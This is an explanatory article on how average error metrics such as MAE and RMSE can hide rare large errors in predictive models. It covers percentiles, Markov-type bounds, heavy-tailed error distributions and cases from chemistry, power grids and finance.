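# Why average error metrics such as mean absolute error can mislead about the worst-case behaviour of predictive models

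## Average error, large errors and the meanings of "worst case"

A predictive model uses the facts of a case to estimate something nobody has measured yet, such as tomorrow's peak temperature or the energy of a new molecule. Before anyone relies on the model, its developers usually test it on cases with known true values that were not used to build it. The test produces one error per case, sometimes many thousands in all, and the developers summarize these in one or two figures for publication. For predictions on a continuous scale, the figure is usually the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the difference between the predicted and true values. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a study of language models that predict questionnaire scores, calls MAE the most common metric for such predictions.

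The MAE is easy to compute and has the same units as the prediction, but it discards most of the information in the test results, because very different sets of errors can have the same average. This matters wherever a single large error does far more harm than many small ones, as with an overloaded power line or a wrong drug dose. An MAE of 1 degree for a temperature forecast doesn't imply that the next forecast will be off by about 1 degree, or that misses of 10 degrees hardly ever happen, though a reader may well assume both. The question is what a user can conclude from a reported average about the next prediction, or about the next million.

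### The basic measures

The signed error of a prediction is the predicted value minus the true one, e = ŷ − y, so it is positive when the model aims too high. (Some fields subtract the other way round.) The absolute error, |e|, drops the sign and keeps the size. Over n test cases,

MAE = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n.

Some chemists call the mean absolute error (MAE) the mean unsigned error, to distinguish it from the mean signed error, in which errors in opposite directions cancel. A model that is 10 too high in one case and 10 too low in the next has a mean signed error of 0 and an MAE of 10.

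The median absolute error is the middle value once the absolute errors stand in order of size. The root mean squared error (RMSE) squares each error before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

RMSE = √((e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n).

The RMSE squares errors before averaging them, which gives large errors extra weight. For any set of errors, the RMSE is at least as large as the MAE, and the two match only when all the absolute errors are equal.

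The other measures keep more of the error distribution, the full account of how often errors of each size occur. The exceedance probability, P(|e| > t), is the chance that a new case has an absolute error larger than some threshold t. The cumulative error curve plots, for every threshold, the share of test cases that stay within it:

C(t) = (number of test cases with |e| ≤ t) / n.

One minus C(t) is therefore the test's estimate of the exceedance probability. The same curve also gives percentile errors. The 95th percentile error, Q95, is the smallest t at which C(t) reaches 0.95, so no more than 5% of cases have larger errors. Likewise, no more than 1% of cases have errors larger than Q99.

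Pernot and Savin (2018), in *Probabilistic performance estimators for computational chemistry methods*, argued for these two readings of the curve because they match what a user wants to know about the next calculation. A user may want to know how likely the model's error is to stay within a given tolerance, or how large an error to allow for at a given confidence level, such as 95%.

### Two models with the same average

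Suppose model A is wrong by 1 unit in each of 100 test cases, while model B is wrong by 0.5 units in 98 of them and by 25.5 units in the other two. B's errors add up to 98 × 0.5 + 2 × 25.5 = 49 + 51 = 100, so its MAE is 1, the same as A's. Slightly more than half of B's total error comes from those two cases.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 1 | 1 |
| Median absolute error | 1 | 0.5 |
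| RMSE | 1 | 3.64 |
| Q95 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Q99 | 1 | 25.5 |
| Largest error | 1 | 25.5 |
| Share of errors above 0.75 | 100% | 2% |
| Share of errors above 10 | 0% | 2% |
| Average of the five largest errors | 1 | 10.5 |

The median and Q95 both favour B by a factor of two. Both figures are correct, since B is the better model in 98 cases out of 100. But a percentile does not show how large the errors above it are, and B's two large errors are above the 95th. *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions* (2025) criticises the median percentage error for being insensitive to large errors, and finds the same weakness in the 90th percentile. In this example, B's failures appear only above the 98th percentile, so Q99 and the maximum both show them.

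The RMSE also separates the models. B's squared errors average 13.25, so its RMSE is about 3.64, against 1 for A. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) therefore prefers RMSE where large errors would be dangerous failures in operation. But the RMSE does not show how large the biggest errors are or how often they occur. A model with errors of 13.25 in about 7.5% of cases and no error in the rest would have the same MAE and RMSE as B, yet its large errors would be about half the size and nearly four times as common. *Free energy profiles for chemical reactions in solution* (2025), which tests a neural network that predicts the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms, treats a low RMSE as necessary but not sufficient for trusting such a model, because it gives no direct information about outliers.

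With slightly different numbers, the tie breaks and the model with the largest errors has the lower MAE. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) compare two constructed models over 100 cases. The first errs by 2 in every case, and the second errs by 0.5 in 95 cases and by 30 in five. The second has the lower MAE (1.975 against 2.000) and the lower median error (0.5 against 2), so anyone choosing on either figure would pick the model with five errors of 30. Its RMSE, however, is higher (6.726 against 2.000). This example shows only that such a reversal can happen, but *Impact of non-normal error distributions on the benchmarking and ranking* (2020) reports one between real methods for computing molecular energies, where the method with the smaller MAE had the larger Q95.

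The average can also hide where the errors fall. A model that always predicts near the middle of the range does badly on extreme cases, but its overall MAE may still look competitive because it does well on the many ordinary ones. For that reason, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* also reports separate MAEs for the bottom quarter, the middle half and the top quarter of the true scores.

Whether the next prediction's error will probably be below the MAE depends on how the errors are distributed. A's errors never exceed its MAE, and 2% of B's do. Pernot and Savin calculated that if signed errors are normally distributed, between 42% and 50% of absolute errors exceed the MAE, depending on how biased the model is. In their test of nine approximate methods for computing molecular energies, 24% to 37% of absolute errors exceeded it. They concluded that a user cannot work out this risk from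 the MAE alone. If the 100 test cases represent future cases faithfully, which is a big assumption for a test this small, B will make about 20,000 errors of 25.5 units over a million predictions and A will make none.

### Four meanings of "worst case"

A model's "worst case" can mean at least four quantities: the largest error possible on any input, the largest error seen in a test, a high percentile of the errors, or the average error beyond a threshold. The MAE determines none of them, although it limits how often errors of a given size can occur. Technical writing sometimes confuses these meanings. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a paper on certifying machine learning applications, describes the maximum error as capturing "the worst-case error a model can make". When developers compute that maximum from test cases, they find the largest error on those cases, which may be smaller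 than the largest possible error.

**The largest possible error** is the most the model could be wrong by on any input in its permitted range. A guarantee that the error will never exceed a given amount is a claim about this quantity. A finite test cannot estimate it without further assumptions, because the worst input may not have been tested, so the largest error found in the test is only a lower bound.

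*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) shows how far that bound can fall below the true value. The researchers trained neural networks to predict how much each generator on an electricity grid should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost. For a benchmark grid with 118 connection points, they drew 100,000 patterns of demand, letting each load vary between 60% and 100% of its maximum. The MAE on the held-out part of that data was 0.31% of a generator's operating range. The largest error on any generator across all 100,000 samples was 35.0%.

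They then looked for the true maximum by calculation. They rewrote the trained network as linear equations and inequalities, with a zero-or-one variable marking whether each artificial neuron is active, and added the conditions that define the correct answer. An optimisation program searched the whole range of demand for the pattern with the widest gap between the network's output and the correct answer. The widest gap it found was 265.7%, more than seven times the largest error in the data. An error can exceed 100% because the network's output may be far outside what the generator can deliver. All these figures are averages over five trained networks.

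The largest possible error is not a fixed multiple of the largest observed error. On a grid with nine connection points, the same method gave a possible maximum of 1.4%, compared with 1.2% observed in the data. On a grid with 57 connection points, it gave 18.6%, compared with 0.5% observed. The worst inputs lay at the edges of the permitted range of demand, which random sampling in many dimensions rarely reaches.

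Such a proof needs a model simple enough to analyse, a bounded set of inputs, and a mathematical description of the truth. Few forecasting problems have such a description. Nobody can write down the equations that define next month's share price, for example. The calculation can also take too long. Venzke and colleagues could not complete it within three hours for grids with 162 and 300 connection points.

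*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, a 2025 follow-up by Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, addresses a harder version of the problem with a faster method that gives a guaranteed upper bound on the worst case instead of its exact value. It measures how far a network's proposals exceed the grid's operating limits, which differs from prediction error but raises the same difficulty. In 5,000 test cases on each of four grids, one type of network showed no violation of the generators' active power limits, to two decimal places. The guaranteed upper bounds for these networks ranged from 2.37 to 38.86 in the standard units of power engineering. The true worst case lies between zero and the upper bound, which may be much too high because the search ran out of time before it could tighten it.

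**The largest error seen in a test** is an exact record of the worst error in the cases tested. It is an unreliable guide to future errors because adding cases can raise the maximum but never lower it, so a short test tends to make a model look better than it is. Suppose B errs by 25.5 in 2% of all cases. A new test of 100 cases would have about a 13% chance (0.98^100) of including none of them. B's largest error and MAE would then both be 0.5, and every measure of error size in the table, from the median to the maximum, would be half as large for B as for A.

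**A high percentile** such as Q95 or Q99 is the error size that 95% or 99% of cases will stay within. A finite test can estimate it if future cases resemble the test cases and enough of the test cases lie near and beyond the percentile. Even then, the estimate may be rough. Using more than 200 molecules, Pernot and Savin estimated the Q95 of one widely used chemical method at 4.4 kilocalories per mole, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.4 to 5.5. They thought it might be pointless to distinguish Q90 from Q95 in tests of fewer than 100 cases.

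A percentile can be the right choice even when the maximum is available. Janssen, Branca and Buck (2026), in *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry*, compared neural networks that replace slow chemistry calculations in astrophysical simulations. They tuned the networks to reduce the 99th percentile error rather than the maximum, because tuning against the maximum would prioritise a few rare failures over the great majority of predictions. Their reasoning depends on the simulation being able to return to the slow calculation where the network's estimate of its own uncertainty is high. A user without such a fallback has less reason to disregard the largest 1% of errors. The percentile could not have been inferred from the mean, since it ranged from about 2.4 to about 11.5 times the mean error across their sixteen combinations of network and dataset.

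**The average error beyond a threshold** measures how large the worst errors are, which a percentile does not. With a threshold of 10, it is 25.5 for B. Statisticians more often quote the mean excess, the average amount by which these errors exceed the threshold, which here is 15.5. Another option is to average the errors in a fixed share of cases, such as the worst 5%, much as banks do with losses when they calculate expected shortfall. This average is 10.5 for B and 1 for A, so A does better by this measure but worse by Q95, although both concern the same 5% of cases.

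A finite test can estimate this average only if some of its errors exceed the threshold, and the estimate depends on those few cases alone, of which B has two. When the error distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution with the same spread, one more case above the threshold can change the estimate substantially. Some very heavy-tailed distributions have no finite average error, either beyond a threshold or overall, so the MAE of a test has no finite value to estimate, although the percentiles are still well defined.

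## How far an average error limits the large ones

The average error on any finite test limits how many of the errors can be large. The absolute errors of models A and B each add up to 100 over 100 test cases, an average of 1. Eleven errors of 10 would add up to 110, so no model with that total can make more than ten errors that large.

The argument works for any threshold. Suppose m of the n test cases have absolute errors of at least t. Those cases alone contribute m × t or more to the total, and the total is n × MAE. It follows that

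m / n ≤ MAE / t.

At most 1/k of the cases can have errors of k times the MAE or more. For example, at most half can have errors of twice the MAE or more, and at most a tenth can have errors of ten times the MAE or more. This is Markov's inequality. It also applies to future cases. The probability that an error is at least t in size, P(|e| ≥ t), is at most MAE / t, if MAE here means the long-run average rather than the average in one test.

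The MAE alone cannot give a tighter limit than this, because some error distributions reach it exactly. *Halving the bounds for the Markov, Chebyshev, and Chernoff Inequalities using smoothing* (Huber, 2018) gives the simplest one, in which every value is either zero or some fixed size a. For example, if ten errors are 10 and ninety are 0, the MAE is 1 and exactly a tenth of the errors are ten times the MAE. At the extreme, one case accounts for all the error, so the largest error in a test of N cases can be N times the MAE. With an MAE of 1, it can be 100 in a test of 100 cases, or 10,000 in a test of 10,000. A larger test with the same MAE therefore puts a weaker limit on the largest error, although the limit on the share of errors above a given size stays the same.

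### Why the limit is usually loose

Few models have errors like these, and for most the limit is much too high because it is calculated as if the small errors added nothing to the total. In *Enhancing Markov and Chebyshev's inequalities*, del Castillo (2023) lowers the limit by dividing only the part of the average that comes from errors above t by t. In one of the paper's examples, absolute errors follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and 0.1% of them exceed 6.908. At that threshold, Markov's inequality gives a limit of 14.5%, and the sharper version gives 0.114%.

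The sharper version needs no extra assumptions, as del Castillo points out, but it does require knowing how much of the MAE came from large errors. A reader can't work that out from a published MAE alone. Anyone who has the individual errors can, but they can also count the errors above t, so they don't need a bound for the test.

An assumption about the shape of the error distribution is more useful to a reader of published results. Huber shows that if larger errors are always rarer than smaller ones, the limit halves to 1/(2k). The zero-or-a distribution breaks this assumption because its errors cluster at one large size with none just below it. The worst distribution that still fits has practically no error in most cases, and in the remaining 1/k, the errors are spread evenly between zero and 2k times the MAE. Half of those errors, or 1/(2k) of all cases, are above k times the MAE.

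### Limits from squared and fourth powers

Many publications report the RMSE beside the MAE, and whatever the merits of each as a score, the RMSE gives a second limit. The same argument applied to squared errors yields

P(|e| ≥ t) ≤ RMSE² / t²,

so at most 1/k² of cases can have errors of k times the RMSE. At ten times the RMSE this is 1%. Statisticians know it as a form of Chebyshev's inequality, which they usually state for distances from the mean rather than from zero. With fourth powers, the limit is the average fourth power of the errors divided by t⁴.

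Model B, which errs by 0.5 in 98 cases and by 25.5 in two, shows how the three limits compare.

| Share of B's errors | 10 or more | 25.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Limit from the MAE | 10% | 3.9% |
| Limit from the mean squared error | 13.3% | 2.04% |
| Limit from the average fourth power | 84.6% | 2.00% |
| True share | 2% | 2% |

Higher powers give the tightest limit at a threshold of 25.5 and the loosest at 10. The squared version gives a tighter limit than the plain one only at thresholds above RMSE²/MAE, which is 13.25 for B. A user who has all three averages can use the lowest of the three limits at any threshold. The largest error in a test also cannot exceed √N times the RMSE, which is 36.4 for B, whereas the MAE alone limits it only to 100.

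These limits are certain only for the test that produced the averages. For future cases, they are only as reliable as the test's estimates of the long-run averages, and estimates for higher powers depend more on a few cases. B's two large errors supply 51% of its total absolute error, 98% of its total squared error and more than 99.99% of the total fourth power. If a new test of 100 cases happened to include no such errors, the limits on the share of errors of 10 or more would be 5% from the MAE, 0.25% from the squared errors and 0.0006% from the fourth powers. The true share would still be 2%, so only the loosest limit, from the MAE, would be correct.

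Junike and Oesting (2025), in *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory*, apply the squared version of this bound to a neural network that other researchers had built to price financial options quickly. The network's reported MAE was 0.0000951 and its mean squared error 0.0000000165, which they interpret as dollars and squared dollars. They calculate that it misprices at most 0.15% of contracts by more than a third of a cent. Using the MAE alone would raise that limit to 2.9%. They think even 0.15% may be too high, because institutions trade millions of such contracts and up to 1,500 per million could be mispriced by more than that amount.

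If the signed errors had a single peak at zero, a result that Carl Friedrich Gauss published in 1823 would reduce the limit to four-ninths of its value, about 0.07%. The result applies at any threshold above about 1.15 times the RMSE.

How far the 0.15% limit exceeds the true share depends on the network's actual errors. Junike and Oesting could check this for a network of their own, which they trained to price a different option and tested on 100 sets of 100,000 contracts. The limits were well above the true shares. Using four powers instead of two brought them closer, but a model fitted to the largest errors came much closer still.

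### What a known shape adds

The limits above have to cover the worst arrangement of errors. A user who knows the shape of the error distribution can work out the actual shares instead. If signed errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with standard deviation σ, then

MAE = σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ.

The MAE then determines σ, and σ determines the rest of the error distribution. The MAE is about 0.80σ and 5% of absolute errors exceed 1.96σ, so Q95 is about 2.5 times the MAE. For the first option-pricing network, the reported mean squared error implies that the chance of missing by more than a third of a cent is at most 0.15%. If the errors were also normal, that chance would be below 10⁻¹⁴⁴. The difference comes entirely from assuming that the errors are normal, which neither published average can confirm.

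Two distributions with heavier tails than the normal show how much the share of large errors depends on the distribution's shape. The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at zero, and its absolute errors follow the exponential distribution, so the share of errors beyond a threshold falls tenfold each time the threshold rises by 2.3 times the MAE. Student's t distribution is bell-shaped and almost normal when its degrees of freedom parameter is large, but its tails are very heavy when that parameter is small. At 3 degrees of freedom, doubling a threshold already far from zero cuts the share of errors beyond it only about eightfold.

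The table compares the three distributions when each has an MAE of 1. The normal and Laplace percentiles match del Castillo's. Those for the t distribution are the values in Purdue University's *Critical Values for Student's t-Distribution* divided by 2√3/π ≈ 1.103, the average absolute value of that distribution.

| Errors with an MAE of 1 | Share above the MAE | Q95 | Q99 | Q99.9 | Errors above 10 per million cases |
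|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 42.5% | 2.46 | 3.23 | 4.12 | practically 0 |
| Laplace | 36.8% | 3.00 | 4.61 | 6.91 | 45 |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 35.1% | 2.89 | 5.30 | 11.72 | 1,600 |
| Limit from Markov's inequality | 100% | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

The three distributions have nearly the same Q95, and the t distribution's is even slightly lower than the Laplace's. At Q99.9, however, the t distribution's value is almost three times the normal distribution's. Under the t distribution, about 1,600 in every million errors are larger than ten times the MAE, while under the normal distribution practically none are. Someone who knows only a model's MAE and Q95 has almost no basis for choosing between these three distributions.

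The agreement at Q95 is also less general than the table suggests. B's Q95 is half its MAE. For the nine methods of computing molecular energies that Pernot and Savin tested, Q95 ranged from about 2.4 to 4.3 times the MAE.

Errors can also have lighter tails than the normal distribution. Pernot and Savin illustrate this with a model that replaces the curve (1 + x)² with the straight line 1 + 2.75x, for values of x spread evenly between 0 and 1. The MAE is about 0.099, and no error exceeds 0.25, about 2.5 times the MAE. Errors of about 0.14 are especially common because the gap changes slowly near the point where the line is furthest above the curve. Pernot and Savin conclude that there is no reason to assume errors are normally distributed when they come from a model's approximations rather than from random noise.

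### Bias and scatter

Even with normal errors, the factor of 2.5 holds only if they centre on zero. A model may also have a bias μ, meaning that its signed errors average μ instead of zero. The absolute errors then follow a folded normal distribution. To construct it, draw the bell curve of the signed errors, fold the part left of zero over onto the right, and add the two heights together. For a positive bias, its average is

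MAE = σ√(2/π) × exp(−μ²/2σ²) + μ × erf(μ/(σ√2)),

where erf(μ/(σ√2)) is the probability that a normal value falls within μ of its own mean. With no bias the second term disappears and the MAE is 0.80σ, as before. When the bias is several times σ, the first term is close to zero and the MAE is practically equal to the bias.

One equation with two unknowns has many solutions, so the same MAE can come from a large constant bias, a wide scatter or some of each. These combinations all have an MAE of 1:

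| Bias | Standard deviation | Q95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 2.46 |
| 0.86 | 0.86 | 2.27 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.81 |
| 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.33 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the model is wrong by exactly 1 every time, like model A. Pernot and Savin similarly note that an MAE of 2 kilocalories per mole is compatible with a Q95 anywhere from 2 to 5.

A developer can therefore lower the MAE while making large errors worse. Suppose a model's errors have a bias of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and a revision removes the bias but raises the standard deviation to 1.2. The MAE falls from 1.00 to 0.96, but Q95 rises from 1.33 to 2.35. The old model was also easier to correct, because a user who knew the bias could subtract it from every prediction.

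If a study reports the mean signed error (the bias) as well as the MAE, and the errors are normal, the two figures determine μ and σ, and therefore every percentile. For example, an MAE of 2.5 with a bias of 2 implies a Q95 of about 6. Pernot and Savin calculated Q95 this way for their nine methods and compared the results with the percentiles they had measured directly. The calculated Q95 was clearly too low for eight methods, and the measurement for the ninth was too uncertain to tell. The method with a measured Q95 of 4.4 had an MAE of 1.2 and a bias of 1.0, which would give a Q95 of only about 2.8 if its errors were normal. The bias was known in all nine cases, so the shortfall comes from the assumption of normality.

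### Errors with no finite average

These calculations all start from a long-run average, which is infinite for some heavy-tailed distributions. Sorting the errors into bands by size, from 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on, shows how this can happen. The errors double in size from one band to the next, while the share of cases falls. If the share falls to a quarter each time, each band adds half as much to the average as the one before, and the average is finite. If the share only halves, every band adds the same amount, and the average is infinite because the bands never end.

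More generally, suppose the probability of an absolute error larger than t falls in proportion to 1/t^α when t is large. The long-run MAE is then finite only if α is greater than 1. Squared error quadruples when the error doubles, so its average is finite only if α is greater than 2. The average fourth power of the error is finite only if α is greater than 4.

For Student's t distribution, α equals the degrees of freedom. With 3 degrees of freedom, the MAE and RMSE are finite but the average fourth power is infinite. The fourth-power limit then rules nothing out, even though any test will produce a finite average to put into the formula. With 2 degrees of freedom, the RMSE is infinite too, and a test's RMSE tends to grow as the test gets longer. Percentiles up to Q95 barely reflect this. At an MAE of 1, Q95 is 3.04, almost the same as for Laplace errors, while Q99.9 is 22.3.

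With 1 degree of freedom, the distribution is called the Cauchy distribution, and even the MAE is infinite. Averaging the signed errors doesn't reduce their spread either. Cook (2024), in *The Cauchy distribution’s counter-intuitive behavior*, compares averages of four independent values, which have half the spread of a single value for a normal distribution but the same spread as a single value for a Cauchy distribution. The lecture slides UO Biostats' *Cauchy distribution* explain that this holds for any number of Cauchy values, so the average of 1,000 is as variable as one value. The largest of n values is typically roughly n times the size of an ordinary value, so it can shift the average by about the size of one ordinary value.

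A test's mean signed error would therefore be no more reliable after a thousand cases than after one. Its MAE would tend to keep rising without limit as cases were added, because absolute errors cannot cancel. Each tenfold increase in cases would add about 1.5 times the median absolute error to the typical MAE. Two teams testing the same model on 100 and 10,000 cases would tend to publish different MAEs, and neither figure would estimate a fixed value. The percentiles of the absolute error are fixed, however. If the median is 1, Q95 is 12.7, Q99 is 63.7 and Q99.9 is 637.

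Many models cannot have an infinite average error. Junike and Oesting note that when a neural network approximates a continuous function over a bounded range of inputs, its error has a finite maximum. Every average of that error is therefore finite. But the maximum may be so much larger than the errors seen in a test that the test's averages behave much as they would if the error had no maximum.

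Even a well-trained model can make errors of this kind when its inputs have no practical ceiling. *Asymptotic analysis of empirical risk minimization on entry-wise i.i.d. heavy-tailed data* (Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima, 2026) analyses a linear model, which multiplies each input by a learned coefficient and adds up the results. The inputs are so heavy-tailed that they have no finite variance, and the prediction errors have the same α as the inputs, which is below 2. The paper calculates what happens as the number of training cases per input grows, and simulations with 128 inputs agree closely with the theory.

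The typical error shrinks faster than it would with normal inputs. If α is 1.5, ten times as much data eventually reduces both the median error and the MAE by a factor of 4.6, compared with 3.2 for normal inputs. But the chance of an error above a fixed threshold falls only tenfold, such as from 1% to 0.1%. With normal inputs, that much more data would reduce a 1% chance to less than one in 10¹⁵.

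Takanami and colleagues trace both effects to the same rare, huge input values. In training, such a value provides a lot of information about the coefficient that multiplies it, so most coefficients become accurate quickly. But a new case may have its huge value in a different input, whose coefficient is still slightly wrong, and multiplying that small inaccuracy by the huge value produces a large prediction error.

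## The case for averages, and what squared error adds

The argument against relying on an average error has three premises:

1. The harm that a model does depends mainly on its rare, large errors.
2. The average error does not determine how often those errors occur.
3. Real error distributions are too irregular for a user to infer that frequency from the average.

Where all three hold, a low MAE is weak evidence that a model is safe to use.

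Models A and B both have an MAE of 1, but only B ever errs by 25.5, so the average error does not determine how often large errors occur. A defender of averages could reply that real models with the same MAE rarely differ so much.

Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, found that language models that answer a similar share of questions wrongly can differ in how often they make severe errors. Other language models graded the answers of 21 models to 10,000 questions, from 0 for a correct answer to 4 for a confident fabrication. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both erred on 58.6% of questions. Towards the severe end of the scale, however, each extra point made errors about 13 times rarer for Ministral and only 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek. Of the 210 pairs of models, 31 had similar error rates but clearly differed in how quickly errors became rarer with severity. These measurements of the decline are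 rough, though. When Wang merged the nine grades into five, the new ranking of the models had almost no correlation with the old one.

The evidence mostly supports the premise that real errors are too irregular. Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, fitted curves to the errors in nine sets of machine-learning predictions of chemical and physical properties. The fits correspond to Student's t distributions with between 0.8 and 10 degrees of freedom, and six of the nine have fewer than 3, which means very heavy tails. Three models tested on the same diffusion data had 2.2, 2.8 and 6.3 degrees of freedom, so knowing which property a model predicts would not tell a user how heavy the tails of its errors are.

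Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues (2024), in *Towards certification*, examined a neural network that predicts how close parts of an aircraft's fuselage are to failing under load. On about a million test cases its R² was 0.999, where 1 would be perfect. A Laplace distribution matched the small errors closely, but both it and the normal distribution underestimated how often very large errors occurred, while a Cauchy distribution greatly overestimated it. Some of the large errors were dangerous because the network had underestimated the risk of failure. Lacasa and colleagues suggest that accuracy was uneven because the training data cover some conditions thinly and the physics of others is harder to capture.

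Errors do sometimes follow a regular pattern. Lacasa and colleagues found a four-parameter distribution that passed a standard test of fit, although they needed the individual errors to find it. Chai and Draxler (2014), in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)?*, point out that variations of the same model will have similar error distributions, so a developer who has measured the whole distribution once may learn something about large errors from the average error of the next minor version. Extending a known pattern to harder cases is less safe. Wang used each model's errors on easy questions to predict its number of severe errors on hard ones, and the prediction was well below the true count for 17 of the 21 models.

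The claim that harm depends on rare, large errors is about how a model is used rather than the model itself, and it is false for some uses.

### When the average is what matters

Suppose each unit of error costs a fixed amount c, and the costs of separate cases add up. Over n cases the total is

c × (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) = c × n × MAE.

Nothing else about the error distribution affects the bill, so A and B cost the same over their 100 cases. If future cases are independent, the total is also predictable. Over a million cases, B's errors would add up to a million, give or take 3,500.

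Electricity trading comes close to this. *Wind Energy* (2013) describes a market in which wind farms sell their output a day ahead and then pay a charge for every megawatt-hour (MWh) they deliver above or below the contract. If both charges are €10 and the hourly forecasts have an MAE of 5 MWh, a producer that sells the forecast amount pays €438,000 over the 8,760 hours of a year, whether the errors are all moderate or mostly tiny with a few huge ones. In such a market, maximising expected revenue in each hour also maximises long-run revenue.

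The charges usually differ, and then the relevant figure is an average that weights shortfalls and surpluses by their prices. The best offer is a percentile of the forecast distribution, at the level

surplus charge / (surplus charge + shortfall charge).

To minimise its average cost, a producer charged €10 for a surplus and €30 for a shortfall should offer the 25th percentile, an amount it expects to exceed three times in four.

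Averages are also easier to estimate. The table gives each measure's standard error (the typical error due to the choice of test cases) as a share of that measure. The figures come from large-sample formulas for a test of 1,000 independent cases.

| Measure | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student t errors, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 2.4% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| RMSE | 2.2% | 3.5% | no finite value |
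| Q95 | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.6% |
| Q99 | 4.2% | 6.8% | 11.2% |

The MAE is more precise than either percentile in all three columns, and the gap widens as the tails get heavier. This advantage ends at 2 degrees of freedom, where the variance of the absolute errors becomes infinite and the percentiles are the more dependable estimates. Two of Pernot's nine fits had fewer than 2 degrees of freedom.

*Mean absolute error and root mean square error* (2017), a paper on ocean forecasts, also states that the MAE has a lower sampling variance than the RMSE when errors are normal. This is true of the raw variances, but the MAE is also smaller than the RMSE. Relative to its size, the RMSE is slightly more precise than the MAE for normal errors, as the table shows.

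The stronger argument for the MAE over the RMSE is that it reacts less to faulty reference data. Suppose a misplaced decimal point in one of model A's 100 true values turns an error of 1 into an apparent error of 100. The MAE rises from 1 to 1.99, the RMSE from 1 to 10.05 and the largest error from 1 to 100. Q95 stays at 1, so percentiles can be even more resistant. For this reason, *Mean absolute error and root mean square error* recommends the MAE for real-time work, where bad observations are likely, but allows that the RMSE may be better for large samples that have passed quality control. However, a real model failure of the same size would affect the MAE just as little, so this resistance is a benefit only when the outlier comes from faulty data.

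### Where the defence stops

The defence fails when costs jump at a threshold. If an error above 10 trips a power line and smaller errors do no harm, A never causes a failure and B causes about 20,000 in a million cases. The total cost then depends only on the probability that an error exceeds 10.

The MAE also fails when the price per unit of error varies, as well as the size of the error. *When and How Should a Power Trader Engage in Arbitrage?* (Heiser, Kazempour and Pourahmadi, 2026) explains that several European markets now settle all deviations at a single balancing price, which can be above or below the day-ahead price. A wind farm's deviation may earn money or lose a great deal, depending on the hour. Because the MAE counts every hour equally, it cannot show whether the large errors fall in the expensive hours.

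Someone who acts on a single prediction is exposed to that prediction's error, not the average. With B, there is a 98% chance that the error is 0.5 and a 2% chance that it is 25.5.

Even over many cases, the total error is predictable only if the errors are not all large at once. Suppose each of 100 wind farms has a 10% chance in any hour of missing its forecast by 10 MWh. If the farms err independently, the total usually stays within about 30 MWh of its expected value of 100 MWh. If one misjudged weather front affects them all, the total is 1,000 MWh in one hour out of ten and zero in the rest, with the same MAE. Real wind farms are somewhere in between. In the Danish data that *Wind Energy* uses, output in two neighbouring zones dropped by a similar amount in the same hour. The paper notes that a trader who takes such dependence into account, or who is averse to risk, needs a full description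 of the uncertainty.

Finally, a good long-run average doesn't help a firm that goes bankrupt first. Suppose a firm is paid 2 per prediction, loses 1 per unit of error and starts with reserves of 10. With A, it makes a profit of 1 on every case. With B, its profit also averages 1, but it makes 1.5 in most cases and loses 23.5 in the rest. A large error in any of the first nine cases would bankrupt it, and the chance of that is about 17%.

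### What squared error adds

The RMSE responds to some of these differences, and a short derivation shows how. Write each absolute error as the MAE plus a deviation dᵢ, so that |eᵢ| = MAE + dᵢ. Squaring this and averaging over all cases gives

RMSE² = MAE² + 2 × MAE × (average of dᵢ) + (average of dᵢ²).

The deviations from an average always average zero, so the middle term vanishes. The last term is the variance of the absolute errors, which leaves

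RMSE² = MAE² + variance of the absolute errors.

For A, this is 1 = 1 + 0, and for B it is 13.25 = 1 + 12.25. The RMSE therefore combines the average size of the errors with how unequal they are. It rises when a few errors are much larger than the rest, but many different distributions have the same variance.

*A Visualization for Comparative Analysis of Regression Models* (2026) gives an example of a model with an MAE of 0.5 and an RMSE of 15.81. One error of 500 among 1,000 otherwise perfect predictions would produce both figures. A model that errs in 0.2% of cases, with errors that follow an exponential distribution averaging 250, would produce them too. This second model errs by more than 1,000 about 37 times in a million, while the first never errs by more than 500.

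Dividing the RMSE by the MAE gives a check on whether errors are normally distributed. The ratio is about 1.25 for normal errors centred on zero and lower for normal errors with a bias. For Laplace errors it is 1.41. The averages in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* give ratios of 1.54 for a model of Californian house prices and 1.86 for a model of household electricity use. Ratios this far above 1.25 in a large test are strong evidence that the errors do not follow a single normal distribution, though they do not show which distribution is correct.

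### The dispute over MAE and RMSE

Earth scientists have argued about whether to report the MAE or the root mean squared error (RMSE). Willmott and Matsuura (2005), in *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE)*, called the RMSE an inappropriate and misinterpreted measure of average error. They wrote that the RMSE depends on the variability of the errors and the square root of their number as well as on their average size, whereas the MAE is unambiguous.

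The variance identity supports the point about variability, but the point about the number of errors is weaker, because √n × MAE is only the highest value the RMSE can take. In simulations by Chai and Draxler, with normal errors and a true RMSE of 1, five samples of four errors gave RMSEs from 0.65 to 1.48, while five samples of 100,000 all gave 1.00. The RMSE tends to keep growing with the size of the test only when the average squared error is infinite.

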